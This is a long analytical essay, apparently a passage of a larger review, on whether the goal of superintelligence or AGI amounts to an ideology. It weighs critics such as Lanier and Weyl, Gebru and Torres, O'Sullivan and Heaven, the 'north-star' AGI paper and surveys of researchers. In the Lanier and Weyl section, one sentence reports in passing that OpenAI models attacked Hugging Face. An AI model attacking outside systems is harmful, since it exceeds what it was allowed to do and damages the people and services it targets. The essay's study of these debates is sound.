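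Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote it as vague support for acceleration, although its calculation leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. A defender answered that the interests of existing people could be one component of a fuller view. That is a fair defence of the research. But *Astronomical Waste*, in which Bostrom studied the interests of future generations, recommends enormous patience, and anyone who gives those interests much weight will favour a delay longer than the one that is optimal in the 2026 models.

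### A means to everything

Bostrom puts numbers on the benefits, but many advocates say only that superintelligence will solve disease, poverty and climate change, along with problems nobody has thought of yet. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter, points out that enthusiasts seldom explain how superhuman abilities would solve any of these. Critics can build their best argument about ends and means from this. People who choose a means rationally compare it with the alternatives. If advocates say that superintelligence will do everything, including whatever an alternative does, then no alternative can look better. They would never switch, so they act as if superintelligence were an end, even if they sincerely want the benefits.

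Defenders can reply that people reasonably value general-purpose means without listing their uses. Nobody in the 1880s could have listed everything electricity would be used for, and governments fund basic science without knowing what it will lead to. Someone who saves money without a particular purchase in mind is not a miser, provided she will spend it when something worth buying comes along. Klotz (2026), though a critic of the pursuit of AGI, explains well in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* why intelligence is also such a means. He calls it a "meta-capability" because it helps whoever has it to acquire other capabilities.

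The reply is right that people can want something as a means without being able to list all its uses. But early customers bought electricity to light rooms, and could compare the bill with the price of gas. Governments spread their science budgets over thousands of projects and can look back at what earlier ones produced. In both cases people could decide how much to spend, which is difficult when the promise is to solve everything.

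Suppose a foundation has $10 billion to spend on saving lives. A programme against one disease would save 400,000 lives with the first $5 billion and 200,000 with the second, because it would treat the easiest patients to reach first. A general AI system costs at least $5 billion and saves nobody unless it works. Spending $10 billion on it instead of $5 billion raises the chance of success by half, for example from 10 per cent to 15 per cent.

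If the foundation puts half its money into the system, it gives up 200,000 lives. If the system would save 10 million people when it works, a 2 per cent chance of success makes up for this. Putting in the other half means giving up a further 400,000 lives, and is worthwhile only if the chance of success with $5 billion was already above 8 per cent. With other payoffs, the thresholds are very different.

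| Lives saved if the system works | Chance of success with $5 billion that justifies spending half the budget | Chance of success with $5 billion that justifies spending all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | no chance is high enough |
| 10 million | 2% | 8% |
| 1 billion | 0.02% | 0.08% |

If success would save 10 million lives and has a 5 per cent chance of happening, the foundation should split its money. It could expect to save 900,000 people, compared with 600,000 if it spent everything on the disease and 750,000 if it spent everything on the system. If the general system also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that kills a billion people, the expected loss is a million lives, and the disease programme is best again.

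In the table's bottom row, the foundation should bet everything on a system with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of working. Nobody can estimate the chances of a new technology that finely. If advocates can also raise the payoff whenever someone doubts the odds, no evidence about the disease programme will change the decision. The critics are right to object to this way of arguing, but they would be wrong to say that every general-purpose goal has this fault. Advocates can avoid it by giving a probability and a payoff, and by saying what would make them lower either. Son's forecast of how much of world output ASI companies will produce is bold, but investors can use it to compare ASI with other investments, which they can't do with his hope that ASI will solve unforeseen problems.

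### Whether general intelligence is valuable at all

Klotz's August 2026 paper argues that nobody has established the value of general intelligence over evolutionary time, though most people on both sides assume it. Horseshoe crabs and their relatives have lasted more than 450 million years and cyanobacteria at least 2.7 billion, with nothing like general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* is only about 300,000 years old. When an asteroid wiped out roughly three quarters of all species 66 million years ago, small bodies and flexible diets helped animals survive, and palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the reasons. Larger brains seem to help individual birds live longer, but mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, partly because they have fewer young.

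Klotz also thinks general intelligence is the only survival strategy that produces threats to the species that has it, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He argues that even a well-aligned AGI would have the same problem, because any mind that can reshape its surroundings can do so in ways it fails to predict. He wants supporters of AI research to have to show that the risks are manageable, but he does not conclude that the research should stop.

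Klotz's evolutionary comparison is weaker than it looks because it compares one species with whole groups of species. No single species of horseshoe crab has lasted 450 million years, and a typical animal species lasts a few million, so humanity's 300,000 years show very little. He admits that survivorship bias is also a problem, since he picked groups that happened to survive. Past mass extinctions also can't show how general intelligence fares in a catastrophe, because no species had it then.

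Cyanobacteria are also a poor example of a safe way to live. They filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which probably poisoned many other microbes and may have helped cause an ice age that covered most of the planet. Organisms with no intelligence can evidently endanger themselves and everything around them, although they do so much more slowly and can't foresee the danger.

More importantly, advocates of superintelligence promise cures, growth and security within decades, not survival over hundreds of millions of years, and Klotz accepts that intelligence has helped people with problems on that shorter timescale. He replies that these benefits bear on survival and that intelligence may create dangers faster than it removes them. The worry about dangers is serious, but the evidence for it comes from the last century of weapons and biology, and the horseshoe crabs add little to it. Klotz also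 asks research funders to explain why they think general intelligence is valuable. That request doesn't depend on the crabs either, and a funder who answered it would have to name the purposes that the substitution test requires.

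## What it means to call the goal an ideology, and whether the charge holds

Wanting superintelligence may be part of an ideology in the neutral sense, but so may wanting to ban it. The charge depends on the critical sense, in which calling a belief ideological accuses its holders of being wrong or misled in a way that benefits someone powerful.

### Three ways a belief can be ideological

In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished three grounds for the charge. A belief can be ideological because it is false or unsupported, because it serves to keep some group in power, or because of its origin.

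A mill owner in 1840 might believe that a law of nature fixes wages, so that no union or parliament can raise them. This belief is ideological on all three grounds. It is false, because wages depend partly on laws and bargaining. It helps him keep wages low, especially if his workers share it. He may also hold it because he would be ashamed to admit that he could pay more.

Geuss listed several errors typical of ideological beliefs. People mistake a value judgement for a fact, a social arrangement for a natural one, or one group's interest for everybody's. They may also fail to notice that a belief is true only because they act on it. When the accusation is about a belief's origin, it is strongest if people hold the belief for a motive they could not admit to, and would give the belief up if they recognised the motive.

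These grounds don't always go together. News that an opposition leader took bribes may keep a bad government in power and still be true. Tommie Shelby, in *Ideology, Racism, and Critical Social Theory* (2003), therefore combined falsity with function, calling a widely held belief ideological if it misrepresents social reality and thereby helps to sustain oppression. The bribery story doesn't fit this definition because it is true. The mill owner's belief fits only if its error helps to sustain oppression, for example by persuading his workers not to strike. Sally Haslanger, whose view is similar, adds that an ideological belief can be true. If a country keeps girls out of mathematics lessons, its people may correctly observe that women there are worse at mathematics, and wrongly conclude that the difference is natural.

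Criticizing a belief for its origin risks the genetic fallacy, the mistake of inferring that a belief is false from how people came to hold it. A bad origin can show that a belief needs better evidence, but not that none exists. For example, a stockbroker on commission may tell a client that a share will rise, and be right. Because of the commission, his word alone gives her no good reason to expect the rise. She needs to look at the company's accounts, and once she has, the commission no longer matters.

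### Two older national goals

Shelby's definition of ideology is worth testing on goals that most people find acceptable, because a definition that applied to every large ambition would be no use for criticizing the goal of superintelligence.

In 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. The Apollo programme served powerful interests, including aerospace companies and a government that wanted to outdo the Soviet Union, but it was not ideological on Shelby's definition because it did not depend on misleading people. Kennedy told the head of NASA in private that he was "not that interested in space", but he had openly presented the programme as part of the contest with the Soviets. Engineers had good reason to think a landing was possible, and everyone would be able to see whether it had happened. People could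 still reasonably object to the cost.

Economic growth is a more mixed case. Much evidence supports the belief that sustained growth helps poor countries escape poverty. But a minister who says that growth helps everyone, so nobody needs to ask who gets the money, is mistaking some people's interest for everyone's. If voters believe him, the rich will keep more than they otherwise would. Another minister could pursue the same rate of growth to pay for hospitals, and could publish figures on who gains, without misleading anyone.

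The charge applies to beliefs, not goals, because goals can't be true or false. People who want superintelligence defend the goal with the beliefs that superintelligence is likely, that it is inevitable, that it will benefit everyone, and that the people building it are the right ones to guide it. Someone can accept the first belief and reject the rest. The four best-known versions of the charge target different parts of this set.

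### Lanier and Weyl on hidden labour

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, and the economist Glen Weyl published "AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology" in *Wired* in March 2020. They criticized the belief that machines designed by a small technical elite can and should become independent of people and replace them. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, they ended by warning that an automated dystopia would triumph if liberal democracies merely accepted it as inevitable.

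1. AI systems depend on the work of huge numbers of people, who write the text and label the pictures from which the systems learn.
2. Describing the systems as autonomous minds hides this work.
3. While it stays hidden, the owners of the computers can keep the proceeds.
4. So the description is ideological.

This fits Shelby's definition closely, because the owners supposedly profit from the misdescription itself. Lanier's earlier essay, *The Myth Of AI*, gave the example of translators, whose work goes into the text collections that automatic translation needs. Telling them that they are helping the AI reminded him of telling labourers that they are building pyramids for a god, when in fact an elite benefits.

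Other researchers share the view that AI is made of people. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that large models are a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, as writing and pictures are, and that it is a mistake to think of them mainly as intelligent agents. Weyl applied the idea to superintelligence in a talk at Harvard in November 2025, saying that it is "already all around us" in corporations, democracies and religions (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, 2025). Bostrom's definition deliberately excludes such things, so Weyl is talking about something different. His other claim is more useful: AI systems cut off from people become dangerous, because they lack the feedback that would keep them stable, and unproductive, because they play no part in how people work.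 Engineers could test that by comparing such systems with ones designed to stay connected to people.

The argument's second premise does not follow from its first. A system that learned from people may still be an agent, just as a surgeon who learned everything from textbooks is still a surgeon. Some systems also need little human material. DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had learned largely from human writing, but that did not prevent the attack.

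The third premise has also become weaker since 2020, because the work is no longer well hidden. Authors and artists have sued AI companies over it, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books. The plaintiffs could make their claims without denying that the models are intelligent. Lanier and Weyl are right that some people have an interest in describing AI as a mind, but copyright law and bargaining power explain more about who gets paid.

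### The TESCREAL bundle

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a historical charge. They set it out in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from the research institute that Gebru founded, introduces the paper by asking how AGI came to be a dominant goal in AI. Their answer is that much of the motivation comes from seven related movements, and that the values behind them have their roots in eugenics. Torres explains each movement in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, in roughly the order in which they appeared:

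- Transhumanists want to use technology to re-engineer human beings, so that people could live indefinitely or think far better than anyone does now.
- Extropians formed the first organised transhumanist movement, around 1990, and believed in perpetual progress. Little of the movement survives.
- Singularitarians expect technology to start advancing faster than people can follow, perhaps because AI will improve itself.
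- Modern cosmists, such as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, hope that people will merge with machines, upload their minds and eventually re-engineer space and time.
- Rationalists, a community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, try to reason better.
- Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good.
- Longtermists give great weight to the far future, because most of the people who will ever live may live then.

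From these Gebru and Torres build an argument with three premises.

1. The movements form a single bundle, with many of the same members and the same vision of a technological utopia.
2. The bundle is a central reason why companies are trying to build AGI.
3. It descends from eugenics, and some of its leading figures still have eugenicist attitudes.

They conclude that the goal of AGI carries the bundle's values with it, and that people who reject those values should not accept the goal.

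The movements do overlap in membership. Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement, helped found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the main effective altruist organisation. Torres links the movements to companies through Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind who also co-founded two organisations concerned with existential risk. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation with Torres, Gebru says Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists. Torres accepts that profit also motivates Microsoft and Google, but considers the bundle "no less integral" to the race.

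In the same conversation, Torres divides eugenics into two waves. First-wave eugenicists tried to change who had children. The second wave began in the 1970s, when genetic engineering made it possible to imagine altering people directly. Transhumanism connects the two, because first-wave eugenicists developed it by asking why anyone should stop at the best possible human. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres also cites more recent attitudes, including those in a passage where Bostrom worries that less intellectually able people will have more children, and in a racist email he sent to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s, for which he apologised in 2023.

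Tracing the goal of AGI back to eugenics proves little by itself. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed correlation and regression, and later eugenicists built much of modern statistics. That history doesn't make a drug trial suspect for using regression. Gebru and Torres also say that eugenic attitudes persist. Offensive views among prominent transhumanists are a good reason to distrust their judgement about who matters. But building AGI involves no selection of parents or embryos, and a company could want it without ranking human beings. The link is direct for someone like Goertzel, who, according to Gebru, wants AGI in order to create beings that are no longer human. To extend the charge to OpenAI or Meta, she would have to show that the people who run them have the same motive.

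The bundle also contains people who want superintelligence banned. Torres counts both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen as members. Yudkowsky wants governments to halt AI research and expects everyone to die if they don't, while Andreessen thinks developing AI is a moral obligation. Torres explains that the two want a similar utopia but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone before it is achieved.

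In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts part of the charge. Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that citizens should choose their leaders by voting. Outsiders may need someone to point these assumptions out. But Brennan objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone taking part. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists, and some of them fund malaria nets.

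If the same worldview leads one person to build superintelligence and another to demand a ban on it, the worldview can't be what makes companies build it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* replies that those most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. There is some truth in this, since fear that others would build AGI badly was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. But this is a claim about the effects of warning people, and it doesn't depend on Huxley's connection to eugenics.

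The second premise has another problem. Brennan defines singularitarianism as the belief that people will create superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Anyone who sets out to build superintelligence almost has to believe this, so learning that the builders are singularitarians explains nothing. Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the movements as a "TESCREAList", so a builder needs only one more link to qualify.

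The history is also disputed. James Hughes, a sociologist and left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh argued in a 2023 essay that the acronym lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles, and that the accusation resembles a conspiracy theory. Two of the scientists who inspired transhumanism, J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, were Marxists, which fits badly with an account that leads to Silicon Valley's move to the right.

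Other critics also disagree about which ideology is to blame. The Friday Times' *AI, Silicon Valley Ideologies And The Meaning Of Humanity* names longtermism, transhumanism and technocracy, a 1930s movement for rule by engineers. CounterPunch's *The New Religion of AI Accelerationism* (2026) focuses on the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that capitalism's own dynamics lead to superintelligent AI and that nobody can stop it. Lawfare reports that the writer Adam Becker, another critic, calls the ideology "sprawling and ill defined". These critics may all be describing parts of the same culture, but if the ideology were the main cause of the race, they would probably agree more about what it is.

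### O'Sullivan on prophecy and authority

O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, focuses less on what the builders believe than on what they gain from their prophecies. His argument has four main steps.

1. The loudest predictions of superintelligence come from the people building it.
2. By predicting something both wonderful and deadly, they make themselves look indispensable as its guardians.
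3. Repetition makes the prediction seem inevitable, so money and talent follow it and alternatives starve.
4. The prophecy is therefore a strategy for power.

O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, credits Bostrom with organising a confused set of fears into a rigorous framework. He also says that the abstract reasoning of Yudkowsky's circle later helped more practical work on safety. But he objects to what happens to the ideas when politicians and companies take them up.

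The step about guardians is the most original, and it is partly right. Knowing how to train a model makes a person an expert on what the model can do, but not on employment, international relations or whether the public should accept a risk. A legislator who asks a chief executive how society should be run because he runs an AI company is giving him authority he hasn't earned, based on the prophecy. An essay in Prospect from autumn 2026 makes a similar point about Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. It complains that commentators assumed insiders must know best, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender on how critics from outside the industry end up in the "sceptics box".

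But O'Sullivan also says that the guardian's role requires "minimal regulation", and his own examples suggest otherwise. He complains that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce and the European Union's AI Act focus too much on the largest and most advanced models, which are the ones the prophets sell. The executive order obliged the makers of these models to share technical information with the government. The prophecy therefore brought them government oversight, which makes it at best an unreliable way to avoid regulation, although President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. O'Sullivan can reply that such rules displace better ones about surveillance and working conditions, but then his objection is that the prophecy distracts regulators, not that it helps companies escape control.

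O'Sullivan's main case study is OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors had gone. He concludes that it was always about profit and never about saving humanity. If so, the episode is weak evidence that the belief in superintelligence sustains power. Microsoft had influence because it supplied the money and the computers, and employees had it because they could leave. The side that lost was the non-profit board, which OpenAI's founders had set up precisely because they took AGI seriously.

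O'Sullivan's claim that the prophecy is self-fulfilling is stronger. Researchers who might have worked on other kinds of AI join laboratories that are scaling up language models, and so, as he puts it, "The future narrows to match the prediction". This fits Haslanger's pattern, in which people produce a fact by acting on a belief and then mistake it for a natural fact. The effect has limits, since people cannot build a machine that physics or engineering rules out, however firmly they believe in it. But their belief can make superintelligence arrive sooner and ensure that nobody has developed the alternatives by then.

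He also points out that experts have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the last century. He thinks the moving date serves a purpose, being close enough to attract investment but too far away for anyone to be held to account. To show this, he would need to explain how the date's usefulness leads people to choose it, since forecasters without investors also often pick dates twenty years away. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* suggests one explanation. It accepts that there are plenty of true believers, and says that their vision became the industry standard partly because it was convenient for the companies.

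Suppose ten researchers with a range of honest opinions about AI start companies, and investors give most of their money to the three who expect the most from it. Ten years later those three lead the industry, and all of them sincerely believe that superintelligence is near. Nobody planned this, but their agreement is poor evidence about superintelligence because they would agree whether or not it was near. This account is better than one in which executives cynically invent a prophecy, and it explains why the leaders' sincerity does not answer the charge.

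### Heaven on conspiracy theories

Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, makes the version of the charge that depends most on the idea of AGI being false. He writes that a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "is not a technology" but "a dream, unmoored from reality", and that once readers see this, they will notice other parallels with conspiracy thinking. HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) reports that Jeremy Cohen, an anthropologist Heaven consulted, finds magical thinking in the popular idea of AGI and connects it to the religious imagery in today's conspiracy theories. Heaven also describes Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, leading colleagues at OpenAI in chants of "Feel the AGI!"

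The comparison is imperfect, as conspiracy theorists usually explain events by a secret plot, whereas OpenAI and SoftBank announce their plans to shareholders and newspapers. But both kinds of belief can be resistant to evidence. Someone who counts each new model as proof that AGI is near, and each disappointment as a short delay, has stopped testing the belief. A vague definition of AGI makes this easier. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that even the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. If she is right, a prediction about AGI will be hard to refute. This criticism does not apply to forecasters who name a task and a date.

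"Not a technology" is true of anything that engineers have yet to build, as it was of the aeroplane in 1890. The important part of the charge is "unmoored from reality", which requires evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. Chanting is not evidence either way, since football crowds chant for both winning and losing teams.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) handles a similar comparison more carefully. The essay lists technological catastrophes that people have expected over several decades, from nuclear war to overpopulation, and looks for a social explanation of why such predictions keep spreading. It rightly avoids the genetic fallacy by treating the plausibility of each prediction as a separate question, because each has its own reasoning. The record of failed predictions is still some reason for doubt, though less than it seems, because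 only people whose civilisation has survived can compile such a record.

Some organisations also benefit from scepticism about superintelligence. Mind Matters, which quotes Heaven with approval and adds that "fame and fortune lie in spinning the tale that terrifies", belongs to the Discovery Institute, an organisation best known for promoting intelligent design. It has an obvious reason to welcome the claim that machines will not rival the human mind. Machine Learning Times also reprinted the argument, and its parent company runs conferences on predictive analytics, an older and less glamorous branch of AI. More importantly, an AI company that wants to avoid strict rules benefits if officials think superintelligence is a fantasy. These interests do not count against Heaven's argument, and the interests of Altman's shareholders do not count against Altman's. Almost everyone who could be consulted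 about AI has some interest in the subject, so an interest alone cannot be enough to discredit a belief.

### Which beliefs the charge fits

The belief that superintelligence is inevitable is the most open to the charge. It is unsupported, because superintelligence will exist only if companies keep trying to build it and governments keep letting them. Treating the result of those choices as a fact of nature is one of the errors on Geuss's list. The belief can also lead people to stop objecting. In Sirius's interview *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres recalls first criticising transhumanism and then accepting it, partly because the technologies seemed inevitable. This is only one person's memory, but it shows how someone can drop an objection that nobody has answered. Zuckerberg invited readers to do the same in his *Wall Street Journal* article,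 and Meta would benefit if they did.

For company leaders who talk like this, the charge meets the tests of falsity and function. To meet Shelby's full definition, the critics must also show that the leaders' power is oppressive or at least unjust. O'Sullivan comes closest to showing this, by arguing that a few executives are making choices for everyone without having to answer to the public. Readers who think competition and ordinary law already hold these executives to account will not accept that argument.

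The promise that superintelligence will benefit everybody lacks support, though it may be true. Its role in attracting investment is easiest to see at Safe Superintelligence, which has no product to sell yet. Investors fund the company because they believe a safe superintelligence is possible and worth having. It is much harder to tell how much this belief influences investment in Microsoft and Google, which earn money from AI that people already use.

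The charge of ideology does not fit the forecast that superintelligence is likely. Informed people disagree about the forecast, with evidence on both sides. It is also common among people whose power depends little on it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so he could speak more freely about the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings have brought him influence and donors, but he uses both to demand that AI companies stop.

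For nearly all believers, the origin of the belief is the weakest ground for calling it an ideology. On Geuss's version of the test, a belief is ideological only if people would give it up once they understood why they held it. Transhumanists know about Julian Huxley and are still transhumanists. Employees whose shares depend on the promise of superintelligence are more likely to meet the test, but showing this would require comparing them with equally well-informed people who own no shares.

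The charge therefore applies better to defending the goal as inevitable than to the goal itself. Zuckerberg could stop calling superintelligence inevitable without cancelling any data centres, but he would then have to give reasons why Meta should build it, which readers could reject.

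## Whether the goal distorts research priorities

The claim that the goal distorts research is one of the few steps in the critics' argument that evidence could settle. The fullest version of the claim concerns AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI makes a poor north-star goal, meaning a single distant aim that guides a whole research field. Its sixteen authors, who include Margaret Mitchell, presented it as a position paper at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It contains arguments and citations but no new experiment.

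"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" describes six "traps", or obstacles to setting worthwhile goals, and argues that talk of AGI aggravates all of them. It doesn't claim that such talk created them. If the traps would exist anyway, dropping the goal would leave most of each problem in place.

### The six traps

The *illusion of consensus*, which Mitchell described to Hendrix, is the problem of people using the same word and assuming they share a goal. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test for AGI in which a machine has to go into an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. Mustafa Suleyman's test is whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1 million, according to *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025), a personal account by one of the sixteen. A robotics group and a trading firm could both report progress towards AGI with no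 results in common, and a funder would have no way to compare them.

Disagreement about the goal causes this problem, although people also disagree about what fairness and privacy mean. Superintelligence is a clearer goal in the literature, where most writers start from Bostrom's definition. It is no clearer in company announcements, where Meta uses the word for a personal assistant and Microsoft uses it for a diagnostic system.

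*Supercharging bad science* happens when vague concepts make claims hard to refute. In 2022, Fei and colleagues presented an image-and-text model as a step towards AGI, and described its ability to link objects with their general visual context as evidence of "imagination". The model may have been good engineering, but to show that it had anything like human imagination, the researchers would have needed a test it could fail. Salvaggio compares this kind of mistake to concluding that a bridge understands gravity because it bears weight. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that machine-learning researchers often explore freely and then write up what they found as though they had set out to test it.

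Researchers with modest and specific goals also do bad science, so the pursuit of AGI worsens the problem but did not create it. In 2021, Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 studies that used machine learning to detect or predict the course of COVID-19 from chest scans, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Some teams had used scans of small children as their examples of uninfected patients, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. Claims about superintelligence are open to the same abuse, though a claim that a system beats the best human at a named task is easier to test than a claim that it has imagination.

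*Presuming value-neutrality* means treating a goal as purely technical when it contains a judgement about what matters. One of the authors' examples is the "universal intelligence" that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined in 2007. They scored an agent by adding up its performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts about a thousandth as much. Comforting a bereaved person is far harder to describe in a program than noughts and crosses, so being good at it adds almost nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter had a mathematical reason for favouring simple environments, but a funder who used their score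 as a target would be choosing whom AI should help.

Specific goals also contain value judgements. Someone designing a tumour detector has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each tumour found. A doctor can see that choice and argue with it, but a general score hides thousands of such choices in one number. Field-by-field definitions of superintelligence avoid weighting fields against each other, since the machine must excel in almost all of them, but Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" still leaves open whose interests determine the domains.

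In a *goal lottery*, a goal wins through luck or incentives instead of merit. The name echoes Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery", in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available machines. Today's AI is based on deep learning, the method of training large networks of artificial neurons. Many of the ideas behind deep learning were decades old when chips made for video games turned out to suit it. During those decades, much of the industry invested in expert systems, which follow rules that programmers write.

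Benchmark scores attract researchers in a similar way today, because a top score wins attention whether or not it predicts anything useful. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are wary even of ARC, a set of puzzles that François Chollet designed to reward learning new skills, and which was unsolved when they wrote. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that this model had scored 97.5 per cent on the original version. The foundation had by then moved on to harder versions. Lotteries of this kind are much older than the current enthusiasm for AGI, so AGI is at most a recent winner. Superintelligence would be another if companies chose it to improve their standing with investors.

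*Generality debt* takes its name from technical debt, the extra work that programmers face later when they take a shortcut now. A team building a model only to summarise hospital records has to decide which omissions would be dangerous and test for them. A team building a general model can leave that work to the hospital, which may assume the team has already done it. Gebru and Torres make the related point that engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, which a system built for every purpose doesn't have.

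The wish for generality does lead developers to postpone decisions, though this can be worthwhile. Spreadsheet makers leave nearly every decision to the user, and few people think they should have built separate programs for florists and dentists. The stakes are higher with superintelligence because developers may also postpone decisions about control. Altman and Pachocki may be right to hope that an automated researcher will help with alignment, but if it doesn't, people will still have to solve alignment, with more powerful AI around.

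*Normalized exclusion* is the habit of leaving people out when choosing goals. The authors' example is image software that mistook Black people for gorillas, as Google's photo app did in 2015. When *New York Times* reporters tested the app eight years later, it would not label gorillas at all, which hid the fault without fixing it. The app was a narrow product, so the goal of AGI did not cause the exclusion.

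Pursuing AGI makes exclusion worse mainly because few universities can afford the computing power that current attempts need. Salvaggio adds that labour unions have had little say in a project meant to transform work, and that students who don't believe in AGI rarely train to build it. Both points apply even more strongly to superintelligence, which would affect everyone but could be attempted by only a handful of companies.

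### The recommendations and the case for keeping AGI

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state highly specific goals, that the field pursue many goals by many methods, and that more communities and disciplines help choose the goals. This pluralism would affect budgets most directly. The field would spread computing power more evenly instead of putting most of it into AGI.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the reply that AGI is a good goal that only needs a better definition. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to supply one in 2023, grading systems by how well they perform and across how many tasks, much as engineers grade driverless cars by level of automation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that this mitigates some of the traps, and that they can't rule out further improvements. They still want to drop the goal, for three reasons. People often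 embrace AGI as a way to unify the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. The words "general" and "intelligence" encourage hype however carefully anyone defines them. They also argue that technology should serve people, so if the field must have one overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

The point about unity is the strongest, but it counts only against AGI as *the* goal. A pluralist could let some laboratories pursue AGI while others work on crop diseases. The complaint about hype would also count against "a cure for cancer", which has attracted false promises but is still a worthwhile goal. Benefiting human beings is a less specific goal than AGI and rules out almost nothing, and OpenAI's Charter already promises to benefit all of humanity.

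### What AI researchers say

A survey should show whether researchers only appear to agree about AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) ran one for a report on the future of the field. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) describes that report as the work of 24 experienced researchers. According to the summary of the answers, 77 per cent of respondents prioritised designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile, and 23 per cent prioritised the direct pursuit of AGI.

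The 77 per cent result is weaker than it sounds. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. They chose which topics to answer questions on, and about 55 per cent chose reasoning, 36 per cent *AI Perception vs. Reality* and 31 per cent AI with a physical body. If a similar share chose AGI, the 77 per cent is a proportion of about 150 to 260 people, all of them interested enough to answer.

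The two options are also compatible. Someone who wants AGI presumably wants it to have an acceptable risk-benefit profile too, and respondents may have read "direct pursuit" as pursuit without regard to risk. Salvaggio goes well beyond the answers in taking them as apparent agreement that AGI distracts from better-defined goals. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), most respondents either did not support halting AGI research or thought nobody could enforce a halt.

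The survey is also at least a year and a half old. Its age matters most for another finding, that 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People should revise a forecast like that as systems improve, so it goes out of date faster than a preference about research priorities.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a larger survey with a more open question. They invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take part in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. Asked for the one thing that worried them most, 10.6 per cent of those who answered named malicious use, 5.1 per cent hype, 3.9 per cent the concentration of power and 3 per cent existential risk. Distorted research priorities were evidently not the main worry of many researchers, but this question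 doesn't measure how many considered them a lesser worry.

Tech Brew (2025) reported survey results that come closer to separating expecting AGI from aiming to build it. Among the researchers, 51 per cent said AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, while only 29 per cent wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. So at least 22 per cent expected AGI without wanting the fastest possible progress. That expectation may have little influence on what they choose to study.

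### Whether AI research has narrowed

It is easier to check what researchers study than what they want. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) collected 1.84 million papers from a popular online archive, up to August 2020, and picked out those about AI. An algorithm sorted the words in these papers' abstracts into 750 topics. The team discarded 193 topics as too generic or hard to interpret, then measured how diverse the remaining mix of topics was.

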